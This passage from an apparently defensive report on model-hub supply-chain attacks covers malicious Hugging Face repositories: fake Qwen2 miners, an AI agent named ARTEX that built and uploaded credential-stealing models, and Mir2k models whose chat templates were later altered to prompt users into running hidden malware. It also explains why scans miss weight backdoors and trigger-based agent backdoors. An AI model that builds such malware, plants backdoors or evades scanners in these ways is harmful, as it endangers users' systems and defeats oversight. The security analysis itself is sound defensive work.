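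Outsiders who recorded a file's fingerprint before July can partly check the finding about models by comparing it with the file now online. For the bank in the loan example, the incident shows that trusting the uploader and the hub's owners is not enough, because an intruder could still have changed the files, even without hostile intent.

The Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises an investigation by the firm Pluto Security into a financially motivated attack. Beginning in September, somebody used seven Hugging Face accounts to publish 31 malicious repositories that posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 model. The attack targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards.

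The most popular of these repositories contained no model. If a user allowed custom code to run, a script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker and removed rival mining programs. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the server. The hub's scanners had not recognised the Python code as harmful.

Investigators discovered the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the linked accounts, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. By 28 October the most popular had 28,412 downloads, and together they had more than 32,000.

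It is unclear how many servers the attack reached. Download counts may overstate the number, because automated programs probably make many of the downloads of any new file. One of ModelShield's later discoveries had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload, when few people can have heard of it. Some servers did run the mining program. The attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, and investigators saw nine machines, apparently from a single cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later.

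On 24 November an AI agent published a fake Llama model that stole passwords and keys. JFrog discovered it, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the firm's report. The agent combined custom code, malicious pickle files and a harmful chat template. Fourteen seconds after the upload, it tested the model on its own machine and sent its own secrets to a Hugging Face repository. The leaked secrets identified it as an attack agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

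Five hours later, the same account published a second fake model, which had no weights, and Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Users with current software who had left custom code switched off would mostly have been safe, because recent versions of PyTorch block the pickle files by default and Transformers restricts what a template can do.

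The Mir2k models, which Düzgün investigated first-hand, are different because they worked. The Mir2k account had uploaded two "uncensored" language models in GGUF format. Each file ended with a hidden program for remotely controlling Windows computers. The chat templates were harmless at first, but on 26 November, days after the upload, the attacker changed both so that the model would ask the user to run a command that extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it.

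A check of the templates at upload would have found nothing wrong, because the attacker changed them later. Someone who downloaded the models before the change and kept that version would have had the hidden program on their computer, but no instruction to start it. Düzgün's scan, run on the day of the change, found these two models and three from another attacker, who used the template with a trigger phrase. Together, the five had 2,428 downloads.

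### Whether anyone altered the weights

None of these reports describes a malicious backdoor in a model's weights. The AI agent's two fake models and the most popular fake Qwen2 had no real weights to alter, and Hugging Face found no altered public models after the July intrusion. The Mir2k models did have working weights, but Düzgün locates the attack in the template and the appended data. Somebody had presumably changed the weights to stop the models refusing requests, since "uncensored" was part of their appeal. A user who found that the weights differed from the original model's could have attributed the difference to that change, which would help an attacker who did plant a backdoor to hide it.

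The scans could not have found a backdoor in the weights. For example, a loan classifier might be backdoored to approve any application with a certain pattern in its last digits. It multiplies and adds numbers and returns an answer whether or not the pattern is present. It does not open a password file or contact an outside server, so ModelShield would not flag it. Düzgün's tool checks templates and the layout of files, and MalHug checks code. Düzgün's tool can also rebuild a clean copy of an infected GGUF file, but the copy keeps the original weights, including any backdoor in them.

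A backdoored agent would also pass, because ModelShield runs the model without the agent's software. When the Lazarus trigger appears, the model writes a harmful command, which does harm only when that software carries it out. ModelShield would also be very unlikely to set off the backdoor. If it fed the model 100 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a particular three-token trigger would appear less than once in a trillion attempts.

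A clean result from these scans therefore doesn't make a learned backdoor any less likely, whereas a pass from the Lazarus detector does make a Lazarus edit less likely. For the same reason, the count of five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories is not a usable estimate of how common learned backdoors are.

The incident reports are also biased toward attacks that are easy to detect. Mining slows a server and sends money to a wallet that investigators can watch, and stolen passwords have to be sent somewhere. Two of the attackers above carelessly left backup files or leaked their own keys. An attacker who changed a few weights and waited for the right company to use the model would leave far fewer clues.

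Another, more reassuring explanation is that attackers may not have needed anything more sophisticated than ordinary malware, which benefits them sooner and more reliably. Malware works as soon as a user loads the file, whereas a backdoor in the weights is useful only if the victim uses the model for something valuable and the attacker can get the trigger to it. If so, attackers could turn to backdoors as loading models becomes safer, especially now that AI agents can plant one for less than $30.

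The malicious uploads came from unknown accounts or from impostors using a famous model's name, and none of the reports attributes a malicious model to an established developer. This fits the argument that companies act in good faith to protect their reputations. But the scans covered only public hubs. Outside researchers cannot scan the models a company trains for private clients, so the evidence about those suppliers is weaker.

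### Safer file formats

A pickle file can run code because it is a program. Hugging Face's alternative, SafeTensors, stores only the model's weights and the information needed to read them. Kellas and colleagues report that two independent audits found the format secure. SafeTensors also prevents attacks that append data to a model file, because its loader rejects any file unless the declared weights fill it exactly.

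Many popular models still come as pickle files. Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 44.9% contained a pickle file in March 2025, two and a half years after the release of SafeTensors. Some of these also contained a SafeTensors file, because publishers often keep the pickle file for older software. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 were available only as pickle, and several hundred pickle-only models came from companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft.

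PyTorch's restricted loader opens pickle files but allows only a short list of functions. Kellas and colleagues found that it could not load at least one model in 15.4% of the popular pickle-only repositories they sampled. Some libraries, such as the text-processing library flair, therefore switch it off for their users. A flair model with more than a million downloads also triggers a warning from Hugging Face's scanner, although Kellas and colleagues checked it by hand and found it harmless. Users who see many warnings like this will probably learn to ignore them.

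A user who has a file of weights still needs the model's architecture. Digregorio and colleagues point out that people import the architecture from a library, download it or copy it, so a safe weights file can end up inside a network with an architectural backdoor. Formats that store the whole model avoid this extra step but are harder to secure. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in loading methods that their makers advertised as secure, and each flaw let an attacker run any code. They also surveyed practitioners and found that they put too much trust in settings with reassuring names.

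| Where the attack is | Example | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | One of ModelShield's spring discoveries | SafeTensors or a restricted loader |
| Custom code in the repository | Fake Qwen2 models | Leaving custom code off, with current software |
| Chat template | The Mir2k models and those with a trigger phrase | Reading the template or using a trusted one |
| Data appended to the file | The Mir2k models | SafeTensors, or rebuilding the GGUF file |
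| Architecture | The experiments above | A trusted design |
| Learned weights | The experiments above | None of these measures |

SafeTensors preserves weights exactly, including any backdoor in them. Most of the experimental attacks on checkpoints only need to change some weights, and the altered file would still be valid.

### Signed models

Publishers can sign their models with the same kind of digital signature that one of the proofs uses as a trigger. A user with the publisher's public key can then check that the files are exactly the ones the publisher signed.

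If the July intruder had replaced public models, a user who checked signatures would have noticed the change, unless the intruder had also stolen the publisher's private key. Signatures can also expose impostors, since whoever uploaded the fake Qwen2 models could not have signed them with Alibaba's key. But users have to know which key to expect and refuse files without a valid signature. People who let an unknown account run custom code on their servers seem unlikely to make these checks.

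A signature shows who published a file, not whether the publisher was honest. The person behind Mir2k could have signed both models, then changed the templates and signed again, and every signature check would have passed. Using one fixed version protects against later changes like this, but not against anything in the file from the start.

An honest publisher can also sign a backdoored model without knowing it. A company that compresses or fine-tunes someone else's checkpoint signs the result with its own key, including any backdoor that survived. To trace the backdoor, a user would need a signed record of every earlier version, and each publisher in the chain would have to be trustworthy. If a bank commissions a classifier from Snoogle, a signature proves only that the model came from Snoogle.
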